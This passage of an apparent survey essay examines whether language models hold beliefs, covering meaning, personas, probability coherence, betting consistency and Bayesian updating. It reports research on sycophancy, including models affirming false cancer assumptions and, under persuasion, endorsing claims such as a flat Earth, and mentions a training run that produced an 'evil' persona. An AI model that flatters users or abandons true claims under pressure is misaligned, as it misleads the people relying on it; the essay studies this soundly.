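Hattiangadi and Schoubye also consider several replies, including that a model can borrow the meanings of its words from the people who wrote its training text. Suppose Lucy has only read one web page about the mathematician Peano, and it wrongly credits him with Gödel's incompleteness theorem. When she repeats the claim, she says something false about Peano, even though she knows nothing true about him. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that borrowing a name requires an intention to use it as others do. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark isn't talking about the emperor.

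Another reply is that a word's meaning comes from its role in reasoning. A model might mean "and" by "and" because it correctly infers "A" and "B" from "A and B", and the reverse. One answer is that an electrical gate has the same structure, although its ones and zeros may only stand for high and low voltage. This answer seems right for a single connective in isolation, but it is less convincing for "Lyon", because a model connects that word to thousands of others and far fewer interpretations fit all those connections.

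Even if the argument succeeds, people can still learn from what models write. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that readers give the text an "ersatz" meaning by pretending that a competent speaker produced it. Someone who asks whether any mammals can fly, and gets an answer about bats, takes "bat" to mean the animal because otherwise the answer would be irrelevant. Similarly, the traveller could learn that her flight lands in France without learning that the model believes it does.

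### Photocopies and new names

Lederman and Mahowald think text can have meaning even if whatever produced it has no beliefs. A photocopy of a biography of Shakespeare refers to Shakespeare, even if someone made the copy by accident, because it inherits its meaning from the original.

Models also write new sentences, which are harder to explain. Imagine a program that replaces the name in "Shakespeare was born in 1564" with another name at random. "Plato was born in 1564" is false, but it seems meaningful because the program preserves the structure of the original. Lederman and Mahowald argue that language models preserve something more general, which they call intelligibility. Models produce text that people can understand when they are trained on such text, and would produce gibberish if trained on gibberish.

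Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that a model responds only to statistical patterns. If another community used exactly the same sentences as we do but with entirely different meanings, a model trained on its text would have the same weights. But a photocopier would also produce the same page in that community, and they accept that photocopies usually have meaning. The natural conclusion is that the photocopy and the model's text would both get their meanings from that community.

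Even if a model's words inherit their meaning from its training text, that doesn't show that the model believes what it says. A photocopy also inherits its meaning, and the photocopier has no beliefs. Lederman and Mahowald also describe a case that inheritance can't easily explain. They asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent a new name for that person and describe their life. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who joined the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but if GPT-4 did the task properly, nobody in its training text had used the name for him.

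Introducing a name normally requires an intention to refer to someone. Lederman and Mahowald consider four groups of people who might supply it:

- The people who rated the model's answers in training. But models without this training can probably do the task too.
- The developers. But they could have built the same model just to measure how probable sentences are.
- The user who wrote the prompt. But a random text generator could have produced the same prompt by chance.
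- The reader. But a reader can also find words in marks that the wind has left in sand, and those marks don't refer to anyone.

Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the new names models invent are some evidence that models have beliefs, desires and intentions of their own. This evidence depends on the intuition that "Marion Starlight", one such name, refers to Robespierre. Someone who thinks that readers supply all the meaning of a model's words will say that they supply it here too, and Lederman and Mahowald are somewhat sympathetic to the view that such names don't refer. Even if the argument works, it shows only that a model is the kind of thing that could express a belief, because a novelist who invents a name for a character also has intentions but doesn't believe the story.

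### Chatbots as characters in a game

Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, agrees that a chatbot's outputs are literally meaningless, but holds that they have meaning within a game of make-believe. In the game, a fictional character is speaking, and the text is a prop, like a doll that children treat as a baby.

Mallory's main example is the secretary of Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote ELIZA. She had watched him build the program, but after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum thought such users were deluded, but Mallory compares her to someone who cries when a character dies on stage. If she had really believed the program was an intelligent being, she would presumably have worried about switching it off at night.

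People can learn about the real world from such a game. We treat a calculator as if it were answering our questions, and rely on it because its outputs match the correct sums. Similarly, if "Siri says" a film starts at eight, whether we should believe it depends on how the software gets its information.

Readers of fiction can also infer facts that the text doesn't state. Sherlock Holmes lives on Baker Street, so he lives near Regent's Park, whether or not the stories mention it. Similarly, a traveller could say that the assistant character believes the flight lands in France. This attribution is easy to make, but it doesn't guarantee that the program will name euros when it recommends a currency.

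Mallory's account fits Weizenbaum's secretary better than it fits a busy traveller, who reads the arrival time and books a taxi without seeming to imagine anything. In any case, people who disagree about literal meaning can still ask whether the model has the quasi-belief.

### Claims that the user took for granted

When someone says, "Ana has stopped smoking," we can usually infer that they believe she used to smoke. This inference is riskier with a model's answer, because the answer may contain an assumption only because the user's message did.

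Zhu and colleagues wrote a set of questions, called Cancer-Myth, that contain false beliefs about cancer. Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, cite Zhu and colleagues' finding that models fail to challenge these beliefs. In one question, a woman whose husband has early-stage rectal cancer asks how soon after his colostomy surgery they can make plans. The false belief is presumably that he will need a colostomy. When Cheng and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to rate from 0 to 1 how right the user was, it answered 1.0.

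Suppose a model tells her how many weeks to wait. Its answer presupposes that he will have the operation, and there are several possible explanations:

- The model doesn't know that he may not need one.
- It assumes that she has already discussed this with his doctor.
- It could correct her, but treats her as someone who wants reassurance.

Only the first explanation involves a mistake about cancer treatment. Cheng and colleagues cite their own earlier work, which supports the second explanation in general. They found that models assume by default that the user is a reliable source, and that prompting them to rely less on this assumption makes them less sycophantic, meaning less inclined to affirm or agree with users.

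Their new experiments mostly concern the third explanation. They gave models questions about cancer, trivia and personal problems, and asked them to describe what the users wanted. The questions included 2,000 posts in which people who were in the wrong asked whether they were. For personal problems, the word "validation" appeared in 26% of the models' descriptions on average. For the cancer questions, "emotional support" and "seeking reassurance" were among the most common phrases.

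Cheng and colleagues then tested whether such assumptions influence the answers. They trained probes to predict the assumption ratings from the internal activations of two Llama models. Each probe gave them a direction **v** in the space of activations, which they added to the model's activations **h** while it wrote:

**h**ₛₜₑₑᵣₑd = **h** + α**v**

A positive α strengthens the assumption and a negative one weakens it. Strengthening assumptions such as that the user wanted emotional support made the models validate users more, and weakening them made the models validate users less. Steering made little difference to answers to the cancer questions. The researchers suggest this may be because steering can't supply missing medical knowledge, so ignorance remains a plausible explanation for those answers.

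These results don't show that Llama believed anything about its users. Many of the probes learned to predict ratings from Gemini or GPT-4o, so they may have picked up features of the question rather than Llama's own view of the person asking. Cheng and colleagues explicitly avoid claiming that the assumptions are beliefs.

They also found that people want different things from an AI system than from another person. For questions that implicitly sought validation, participants chose comfort or reassurance as the main thing the asker wanted 94% of the time when the question was for another person, but 58% of the time when they imagined asking an AI system. Models learn from conversations between people, so they may offer comfort that users didn't ask for.

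A model's agreement with a user is weak evidence of what it believes, and so is its acceptance of an assumption the user introduced. If a traveller asks about "my flight to Lyon, Switzerland" and the model recommends a taxi company, it hasn't shown where it thinks Lyon is. The model gives better evidence if it brings up the country itself or contradicts the user about it.

### Claims that the model only suggests

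A colleague who answers a question about euros with "The flight lands in Lyon" suggests that people pay in euros there. We could say more confidently that a model giving the same answer suggests this too if we knew that models understand such suggestions.

Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models*, tested this with ImplicatureX, a set of 271 items. In each item, a remark suggests something and a later remark cancels or weakens it. For example, "We're close to the golf course" suggests that the speakers play golf near their home, until one of them adds, "Unfortunately the house is taking up time." They asked models whether the suggested claim was true or false, with and without the second remark, and measured the probability of each answer. They also had 90 people rate how likely the same claims were.

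This table shows how often people and the best model accepted the suggestion before the cancelling remark:

| Source of the suggestion | Items | People | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Some", suggesting "not all" | 46 | 100% | 100% (Gemma 3 27B) |
| Causal links in newspaper articles | 31 | 90% | 94% (Llama 3.3 70B) |
| Constructed dialogues | 144 | 91% | 81% (GPT-5.4 Thinking) |
| Natural conversations | 50 | 78% | 60% (Llama 3.3 70B) |

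On the natural conversations, every model except Llama 3.3 70B did worse than chance. The gap was wider when a model had to accept the suggestion and then become less confident in it after the cancelling remark. The best model, Qwen 3 32B Thinking, did both in 40% of the natural conversations, compared with 72% for people.

Even the perfect scores for "some" are hard to interpret. Two models also scored 100% when the researchers removed the remark and asked only about the claim. These models answered that "not all" was true even without the remark, so their scores don't show that they inferred it from "some".

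Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues also conclude that models are better at maintaining beliefs than at changing them. In the natural conversations, GPT-5.4 kept its answer after an irrelevant remark 96% of the time, but responded correctly to cancelling and strengthening remarks only 32% of the time each. Part of this difference may come from how the researchers measured the responses. After an irrelevant remark, a model only had to favour the same option as before, but after a strengthening remark, that option's probability had to rise. The researchers estimated GPT-5.4's probabilities from ten answers, so if all ten were already "true", no remark could raise the probability.

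The study tests whether models understand what speakers imply, and a model might be better at implying things itself. But the study gives us little reason to read a model's "some" as we read Lena's. If a model writes that some hotels near the airport run a shuttle, a traveller shouldn't conclude that it believes others don't. It may not have considered the other hotels, and she can ask. Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues propose a test that would be closer to what she needs, in which models continue a conversation and their continuations are checked for consistency with what was implied earlier. They didn't run it because people would have to judge every continuation.

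### An encyclopedia by authors who disagree

If a model's sentence does express a belief, we still need to know who or what holds it, because a model learns from millions of people who disagree with one another. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, studied this with an artificial encyclopedia. One third of its authors believed one set of statements, A, another third believed a different set, B, and the rest believed everything in both, including the contradictions. Each author wrote whole articles alone, and nothing in an article identified its author.

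Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten statements each and trained a small language model on them. Of the new articles the model then wrote, about 31% fitted an A author, 33% fitted a B author and 36% fitted only an author who believed both. These figures are close to the one-third share that each type of author had in the training text. If A and B had no statements in common and the model had picked between them at random for each statement, only about 1 article in 500 would have contained statements from just one of them.

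The model had also learned to represent what type of author was writing. A probe could identify the type from the model's internal state at the fifth token of an article 98% of the time. When Andreas set the starting state to the average for A-type articles, the model wrote A-type articles 89% of the time.

Andreas concludes that this model as a whole has no coherent view of its little world, although it can imitate authors who do. He also argues that we shouldn't expect any model trained on text by people with incompatible beliefs to believe, as a whole, any particular claim. This is plausible for a base model but less clear for an assistant, because post-training pushes nearly all its conversations towards one kind of author.

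The experiment also raises the problem that a belief expressed in a model's text may come from the text itself, whereas we normally assume that a speaker has a belief before expressing it. A language model can begin an article without being committed to any author, and each token it picks narrows down who the author could be. In Andreas's example, a model that happens to write that rutabagas are sentient must then continue as someone who believes this would. Similarly, a model that isn't sure which country a village airstrip is in may write "France" by chance and then keep the rest of the itinerary consistent with that. The itinerary would be coherent even though the belief came from writing "France".

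### Roles, conversations and threads

A model can write as a medieval monk who thinks the sun goes round the earth, and then correctly explain the solar system. The simplest answer is that the weights hold the beliefs a model expresses, but the same weights produce both statements. As Beckmann and Butlin describe it, Shanahan and colleagues' role-play view is that a model can play a wide range of characters. On this view, the monk's claim is part of the role and doesn't show that the model has contradicted itself.

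*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that models learn to simulate many characters in pretraining, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this account, talking to a chatbot is like talking to a character in a story that the model generates. Philosophers disagree about whether anything really has this character's beliefs. *Fictionalism about Personas* distinguishes realists, who say that the model has the persona's mental states, from people who think that it only simulates the persona, and defends a third view, that personas are fictional characters.

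Some beliefs seem to extend beyond a single role. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) describes ten models trained on immediate reactions that stemmed from one core belief. The models' other choices shifted towards the same belief, and the change carried over to other roles. The change depended on presenting the reactions as the model's own replies. The carry-over would be surprising if every persona had entirely separate beliefs, though training may also have changed the default persona in a way that affects how the model plays other roles.

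Chalmers rejects the view that the believer is the model, meaning the abstract function its weights define. Beckmann and Butlin report three of his reasons: the function need not exist anywhere in the world, it doesn't change during a conversation, and its behaviour varies too widely between contexts. The hardware isn't a good candidate either, because a company might process one message in a conversation in New York and the next in Texas, and a single chip can handle many conversations at once.

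A better candidate is the virtual instance, which stays the same instance even if the hardware running it changes. Chalmers prefers a slightly broader unit, the thread. Some services switch between models during a conversation, for example by sending a harder question to a reasoning model. Each model is then a separate virtual instance, but the thread continues because each instance takes over the conversation from the last.

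The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks no believer persists through the conversation, because one step shares too little with the next beyond the transcript and similar weights. Keeling and Street (2026) disagree in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*. They treat characters in a conversation as real patterns, which can continue even when several model instances produce them.

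Beckmann and Butlin reply to Birch that a model also carries forward information from its earlier processing. When Llama 3 70B predicts the token after the 101st, it draws on 64,000 separate links to the 100 earlier positions, each carrying 128 numbers. They think this favours the virtual instance over the thread, even when a service switches models. However, the same weights could recompute all of these numbers from the transcript, so the links add no information beyond what the weights and transcript contain. This is a reason to identify the instance by its weights and text rather than by the stored numbers.

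Beckmann and Butlin also propose two views based on personas. One identifies the mind with a persona in a single conversation, and the other with a persona of the model more generally. They think neither view is easy to dismiss. To support these views, they cite cases in which training a model to write insecure code produced a broadly "evil" persona that appeared in unrelated conversations.

### When are two answers a contradiction?

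Suppose a travel company's chatbot says that a village airstrip is in France, and also says that it is in Switzerland. If two clerks at the company had given these answers, they would disagree, but neither would be incoherent. With the chatbot, it depends on what we count as the believer:

| How the two answers arose | Weights | Virtual instance | Thread | Persona in one conversation | Persona across conversations |
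|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In two conversations, both as the assistant | One believer | Two | Two | Two | One |
| In one conversation, both as the assistant | One | One | One | One | One |
| In one conversation, but the company switched models between them | Two | Two | One | Two | Two |
| In one conversation, once as the assistant and once as a character in a thriller | One | One | One | Two | Two |

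Two answers are evidence of incoherence only if they have the same believer, both are sincere, and the believer had no reason to change its mind between them. In the last row, someone who thinks the instance is the only believer can still deny that it contradicted itself, because it didn't put the thriller forward as true. In the second row, the traveller might have given the believer a reason to change its mind by sending it a map.

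The Lyon inference requires a single believer too. If *i* and *j* are possible believers, the inference combines two beliefs of the same one:

Bᵢ(the flight lands in Lyon) and Bᵢ(Lyon is in France), so Bᵢ(the flight lands in France)

If the reader learned from another conversation that the model places Lyon in France, she has only Bⱼ(Lyon is in France). To apply this to *i*, she must also assume that *i* and *j* agree about Lyon. That is reasonable for Lyon because both conversations share the same weights, but much less reasonable for the village airstrip, where the model may have settled on a country by chance in each conversation. Smolin and Wilder found that evidence from the same instance generally improves predictions of what a model will do, sometimes substantially. So a traveller who wants to know which country this itinerary assumes should look for evidence in the conversation that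 produced it.

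## How well do a model's answers and choices fit together?

Researchers have mostly measured coherence with questions about probability, because the rules of probability are exact. For example, if a model assigns a probability of 0.6 to rain and 0.7 to rain with wind, its answers are incoherent whatever the weather turns out to be, because rain with wind can't be more likely than rain.

### Early tests

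Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5-turbo and two sizes of Llama 2 about 24 pairs of events. One pair was whether a random day in England in 2025 would be rainy and whether it would be cold. For each pair, A and B, the models separately gave probabilities for A, for B, for both, for at least one, and for each without the other. The researchers then combined the answers into sums that should come to zero, such as

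Z = P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B)

"A or B" covers the cases where A happens and the cases where only B does, so the first two terms should cancel the third.

None of the models was fully coherent, though the larger ones came closer. Their errors followed the same pattern as people's on such questions. Sums with as many added terms as subtracted ones came out near zero on average, while sums with extra added terms came out too high.

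Zhu and Griffiths explain this with a theory of human judgment called the Bayesian Sampler. On this theory, a person has coherent underlying probabilities but estimates them from a small mental sample, and then moves the estimate towards 0.5 to allow for the sample's size. If θ is the underlying probability, N the size of the sample and β the strength of the correction, the average answer is

N/(N + 2β) · θ + β/(N + 2β)

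With N = 8 and β = 1, this is 0.8θ + 0.1. Suppose the underlying probabilities are 0.4 for A, 0.2 for B without A, and 0.6 for A or B, which fit together perfectly because 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. The stated probabilities will average 0.42, 0.26 and 0.58, so Z comes to 0.10 instead of zero.

A speaker with coherent beliefs can give incoherent answers. But the pattern of errors alone doesn't show that the speaker's beliefs are coherent, because someone who answered 0.5 to every question would make similar errors. An interpreter also has to check that the answers vary sensibly from one event to another.

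Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, tested logic instead, with items much like the Lyon inference. They asked models whether birds have wings, whether a blackbird is a bird and whether blackbirds have wings. A model that said yes to the first two was coherent if it also said yes to the third. They found no clear trends across models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. Larger Anthropic models tended to do better, but Claude Instant 1.2 broke this pattern and was the most coherent model.

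This test is easy to pass for the wrong reasons. A model may know that blackbirds have wings without having worked it out from anything, and a model that says yes to everything gets a perfect score. (Testing whether a model draws conclusions from facts it has newly learned avoids the first problem.)

### Do models act on their stated confidence?

In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) compared the answers and choices of seven models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and three smaller open ones. They took questions from the forecasting site Metaculus that had opened after the models' training data ended, and measured the probability each model assigned to the events. They then gave the model $100 and the market's probability for each event, and told it to bet in line with its beliefs.

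If a model gives an event a probability of 0.7 and the market gives it 0.5, the model should bet that the event will happen. No model bet in line with its own probability more than 79% of the time, and the GPT models often bet against theirs more than half the time.

Seeing the market's probability may have changed the models' estimates, as it might reasonably change a person's. But a model that moves partway from its own 0.7 towards the market's 0.5 is still above the market, so it should still bet on the event. The models may instead have misunderstood betting. A model that gives an event 0.6 when the market gives it 0.75 should bet against it, because by the model's estimate the market overprices it. The model might bet on the event anyway because it gives the event a better than even chance.

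Pal and colleagues checked whether the models could bet correctly on a fair coin when the market had the odds wrong. GPT-4o and both Gemini models did this perfectly. However, neither side of a fair coin is more likely, so this check wouldn't detect a model that always bets on the outcome it thinks is more likely.

In a second experiment, the models answered trivia questions and could use a reliable search tool if they were unsure. They generally searched somewhat more when their confidence was low, but for some models confidence and searching were almost unrelated. In a third experiment, the researchers told the models that their answers were wrong. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini were the best at keeping the answers they were confident in and giving up the others, while the Gemini models did no better than the small open models.

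A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the things it gives a probability of 0.7 turn out to be true. The average correlation between how well calibrated models were and how reliably they acted on their confidence was only 0.17. The correlation between acting reliably on confidence and doing well at the tasks was 0.51. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) similarly reports that models whose stated confidence was informative mostly failed to use it to decide when not to answer, even when wrong answers carried heavy penalties. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, questions whether stated confidence is best understood as an estimate of whether the model is right.

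These betting results depend on assuming that the models' goal was to win money. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that doesn't assume any particular goal. Its main idea is that a model's stated probability should contain everything its decisions reveal about the outcome.

Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% chance of having a disease. In separate conversations, it orders a scan for 50 of them. If 20 of the scanned patients and 10 of the others turn out to have the disease, the model's decisions contained information that its stated probabilities left out. A general preference for scans wouldn't explain this, because it would apply equally to sick and healthy patients.

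A model that stated random probabilities and made random decisions would pass this test. Yamin and colleagues therefore also require that, as the stated probability of illness rises, the model's decisions shift systematically towards actions that make more sense if the patient is ill.

The tests covered models from several families in four medical settings. The models' decisions revealed information missing from their stated probabilities, but for the strongest models the difference was small. So even when a model states its beliefs, a small part of what it acts on may remain unstated.

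### One degree of belief behind sixteen answers

If a stated probability and a decision disagree, the model may have no stable belief, or it may have one that it expresses badly in one of the two answers. Smolin and Wilder try to separate these possibilities by collecting many answers about the same thing. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three domains:

- Medicine: a patient's profile, from which the model judges whether the patient has chronic kidney disease.
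- Werewolf, a party game with hidden roles: a transcript of the game so far, from which the model judges whether a certain player is a werewolf.
- Social science: descriptions of two conditions in an experiment, from which the model judges whether the first produced a higher average result.

Each case had 16 prompts. In three of them, the model estimated how likely the event was, once as a number, once as a rating from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and once as one of five ranges. In the other 13, it made a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to screen the patient.

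Smolin and Wilder then assumed that a single degree of belief, z, lies behind all 16 answers to a case. For each decision j, the model's chance of saying yes depends on z:

logit Pr(yes to j | z) = αⱼ + βⱼ · logit(z), with βⱼ > 0

Here logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)), which is 0 when p is one half, so the model is equally likely to say yes or no when logit(z) = −αⱼ/βⱼ. This value of z is the model's threshold for that decision, and βⱼ measures how sharply the model switches from no to yes there.

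Suppose a model's threshold for screening is 10%. With a β of 2, it will recommend screening 84% of the time if its degree of belief is 20%, and 18% of the time if it is 5%. With a β of 8, these figures become 99.8% and 0.3%. The stronger models in the study were closer to the second pattern.

Smolin and Wilder assume that when a model states a probability as a number, that number varies around z itself, which puts z on the same scale as a probability.

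These assumptions are deliberately restrictive, because if the curve connecting z to each decision could have any shape, a single number could encode any behaviour, just as strange enough desires can explain any bet. The researchers tried more flexible curves and a second hidden number, but neither noticeably improved the predictions.

They estimated the thresholds and slopes from some of the cases and tested on the rest. For each test case, they inferred z from the three probability statements and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They also inferred z from the decisions and used it to predict the statements. They scored the predictions by how often they put two cases in the right order, so guessing would score 0.5.

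For highly capable models, the scores were between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions accounted for about 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. Weaker models scored much lower, and even those scores may be slightly too high, because the researchers dropped any case where a model failed to give 16 usable answers. For Llama 3.1 70B, this removed 37% of the Werewolf cases.

In a harder test, they used the same α and β for every decision:

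logit Pr(yes to j | z) = α + β · [logit(z) − logit(τⱼ)]

where τⱼ is the threshold that the instructions imply. They could then predict decisions in a domain they hadn't used for fitting, worded in a way they hadn't used either. For the most capable models, these predictions still put nearly all cases in the right order and accounted for roughly 60% to 80% of the variation. Someone who had studied such a model's choices only in Werewolf and social science could predict many of its medical decisions, given some of its other answers about the same patient.

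These results are the best evidence so far for treating a strong model as having degrees of belief. However, all 16 answers about a patient are based on the same profile. Two competent doctors would also tend to agree about who is at risk, so one doctor's estimates would predict the other's decisions even though they don't share a mind. It would help to know how much better a model's own answers predict its decisions than another model's answers do.

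This objection needn't worry an interpretationist much, because a belief formed from evidence should vary with the evidence, and it makes sense for two well-informed believers to agree. But the objection does matter for any claim that the 16 answers draw on one stored state inside the model. Smolin and Wilder don't make that claim, and they accept that a sceptic could agree with all their results and still deny that models believe anything.

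### When a stated probability and a bet disagree

Twelve of the 13 decisions form matched sets of three, which present the same choice in different words. In one version, the model can take a bet that gains r points if the patient has kidney disease and loses 1 point otherwise. If it thinks the probability of disease is p and wants as many points as possible on average, it should accept when

p · r − (1 − p) · 1 ≥ 0

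This rearranges to p · (r + 1) ≥ 1, so the threshold is

t = 1 / (r + 1)

In another version, failing to screen a sick patient is r times as bad as screening a healthy one. The expected loss is then p · r without screening and 1 − p with it. Screening is better when p · r is at least 1 − p, which gives the same threshold. In the third version, the researchers tell the model to screen anyone whose probability of disease is at least t. They set r to 2, 4, 9 and 19, so the thresholds are 33.3%, 20%, 10% and 5%.

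A framing effect occurs when someone chooses differently because of how a choice is worded. Smolin and Wilder found strong framing effects in weaker models and hardly any in the strongest. The weaker models often needed a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision that was worded differently. Of the three models whose thresholds the researchers plotted, GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to the thresholds in its instructions, followed by Qwen3 32B and then Gemma 3 4B.

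Suppose a weaker model gives a patient a 15% chance of kidney disease and turns down the bet with r = 9. By its own estimate, accepting would gain 0.15 × 9 − 0.85 × 1 = 0.5 points on average, so its choice is inconsistent with its estimate. But if it reliably accepts this bet when its estimate is above 25% and declines when it is below, its bets still depend on its degree of belief. In the equation, −αⱼ/βⱼ is then logit(25%) instead of logit(10%), and anyone who knows this can predict the model's choice from its estimate.

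The model's threshold may be too high for several reasons. A person who particularly dislikes losing would also want better odds. Smolin and Wilder take no position on whether such choices are irrational. They suggest that weaker models may have degrees of belief without holding them as probabilities, so turning a degree of belief into a number or a bet introduces errors.

This could explain some of the mismatches that Pal and colleagues found. Their models' bets were about as consistent as a stable policy would produce, with a correlation of around 90% between two versions of the task that had different goals. But a stable betting policy is evidence of the stated belief only if the bets change with that belief, and it isn't clear how much they did. The strongest models in the newer study are also more recent than any that Pal and colleagues tested.

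To find out how likely a strong model thinks something is, we can often just ask it instead of collecting 16 answers. Smolin and Wilder compared predictions based on all a model's other answers with predictions based only on the probability it stated. For the best models, the stated probability alone gave over 90% of the improvement over guessing. It was a much poorer guide for weak models.

### Do beliefs change while a model reasons?

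Models often write out their reasoning before answering, and the reasoning can differ each time. To see how much this matters, Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason five separate times about each of 30 cases per domain, such as whether a certain player was the werewolf. They then continued from each piece of reasoning five times, asking for a probability, which made 750 answers per model in each domain.

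About half the variation in a model's answers to the same case came from differences in the reasoning it wrote before answering. For example, the model can reach different beliefs about a player from the same transcript if its reasoning focuses on her odd vote one time and her helpful suggestions another. The other half of the variation was between answers that followed identical reasoning.

This helps explain why evidence from the same instance usually predicts a model's decisions better than evidence from a different piece of reasoning, though the latter still had some predictive value. In the Lyon itinerary, the difference would matter most for questions the model had to work out while planning, such as whether a 40-minute connection is long enough. The experiment tested only two models, neither among the strongest available, so the proportions may differ for others.

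### Changing beliefs in the light of evidence

Coherent believers also have to revise their beliefs in the right way. Bayes' theorem gives the rule. Suppose a model thinks that a patient has a 20% chance of having a disease, that a test detects 90% of cases, and that it wrongly comes out positive for 10% of healthy people. After a positive result, its probability should be

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 0.69

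Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, studied several ways models can take account of evidence. They measured the "information processing gap", which is how far an update departs from Bayes' theorem. Some methods produced nearly perfect updates. Others seemed to use a learned rule of thumb, and these often led to better results on the tasks than exact calculation did.

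This is possible because a model's other probabilities may be wrong. If the test in the example gives a false positive for 20% of healthy people, the correct answer is 0.53. A model that answers 0.55 is inconsistent with its earlier statements, but much closer to the truth than one that calculates 0.69 from them. Someone who inferred the model's current belief from those statements would be wrong about both what the model believes and how likely the patient is to be ill.

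Models may also become less coherent over time. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) introduces a measure of how closely changes in a model's beliefs match those Bayes' theorem predicts. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) extends this measure to games with many rounds and applies it to both models' stated beliefs and beliefs read from their internal states. In early rounds, the internal beliefs followed Bayes' theorem much more closely than the stated ones, but both followed it less closely as play went on. Llama 3.1 70B's internal beliefs changed by about the right amount at first and by too little later, a decline that a test with a single question would miss.

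*From Prompts to Posteriors* (October 2026) finds that coherence also depends on whether the questions come in the same conversation. Answers from different conversations often violate basic rules of probability, such as the rule that the probabilities of all the options add up to 1. Within a single conversation, stronger models are mostly coherent. But there a model can read its earlier answers and stay consistent with them, as it might after naming a country by chance. Answering can also change the probabilities a model gives. In *From Drift to Coherence*, models answered the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, and their probabilities drifted at first, although the only new information was their own previous answers.

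The study that found violations across conversations used a different standard from Smolin and Wilder's, so the results don't necessarily conflict. A model whose probabilities for a claim and its negation add up to 1.1 may still rank 500 patients correctly and make decisions that match the ranking. Smolin and Wilder also had models reason before each answer, and *From Prompts to Posteriors* reports that models without reasoning fail to update accurately, whatever their family or release year. Small violations matter fairly little for predicting roughly what a strong model will do, but they are a problem when calculating one of its beliefs from two others, because the errors add up.

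### Beliefs given up under pressure

Most people keep some beliefs even when they can't win the argument. Someone who can't answer a clever proof that 2 + 2 = 5 will usually decide that the proof contains a mistake. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) tested whether models protect any beliefs in this way, using five false claims: that the Earth is flat, that the Apollo landing was fake, that Barcelona is the capital of Spain, that evolution is false and that 2 + 2 = 5. They tested eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors available in February 2026, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6.

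The models at first firmly rejected the claims. The researchers then pressed them without offering evidence about the claims themselves. They appealed to friendship and trust, and argued that a model only repeats its training data and so can't know anything. They also used each concession to demand a larger one, and criticised the models' ways of avoiding commitment. A model counted as capitulating if it endorsed the false claim or openly suspended judgment about the true one.

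Every model gave in at least once. The older ones typically did so after three to eight turns, and appeals to friendship and trust were enough. When the user asked DeepSeek Reasoner V3.2 to take a risk and stop hiding behind its training data, it replied that the Earth is flat. GPT-4o also agreed, and described a sun that circles overhead like a lamp.

Some of the newer models kept stating the fact despite these appeals, even if the conversation failed as a result. But philosophical arguments changed their answers. The models first agreed that their confidence was only a product of training, then that this applied to particular facts, and finally they withdrew the fact in question.

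It is hard to say how fragile this makes their beliefs. Sokol and colleagues ran each conversation five times and counted a model as capitulating if it did so at least once, so we don't know how often it happened. They also put suspending judgment in the same category as endorsing the falsehood. But someone can express doubt about a belief and still act on it, as when a student who has just read Descartes says she can't be certain the Earth is round and then books a flight to Tokyo.

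Sokol and colleagues suggest that people would be more likely than models to keep the belief while admitting that they can't answer the argument, but they didn't test any people. They point out that no model did this when it capitulated, but that follows from their definition, since a model that kept the belief wouldn't count as having capitulated.

A larger problem is that the models may not have been sincere. One prompt included an instruction to state the false claim plainly, with no caveats, as "our shared ground", so a model that complied may just have been following it. The researchers excluded answers presented as hypothetical, but they accept that a model could play along without saying so. GPT-4o's description of the flat Earth fits either explanation, because a model that was only pretending could also add consistent details. It would help to know whether the models returned to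 the truth as soon as the pressure stopped, but the paper's descriptions conflict on whether the conversations continued after a model gave way.

After twenty turns of pressure, a model's agreement is even weaker evidence of what it believes than usual. But if a traveller has talked the model into saying that Lyon is in Switzerland, the rest of the itinerary may no longer depend on Lyon being in France, even if that was a safe assumption at the start.

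### From test questions to open conversation

Smolin and Wilder say an important next step is to go beyond single-shot decision problems, in which a model receives all the information at once and makes one choice. Their results already cover some unstated beliefs, because they can predict a decision the model hasn't yet made. But each of their prompts names the relevant event and has the model reason about it first. In the Lyon conversation, nobody mentions France, and a model that would give 16 perfectly matching answers about the country may never consider it while writing the packing list.

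Each test also involves only one uncertain event, so the tests don't show whether a model will combine a belief about a flight with a belief about a city.

An ordinary reader also has much less evidence than the researchers did. They inferred a model's belief about a patient from several answers about that patient, using thresholds estimated from hundreds of other cases, while the reader has only a sentence or two. She doesn't know how likely the model must think a delay is before it mentions one, so she can't infer much about its degree of belief when it doesn't mention one.

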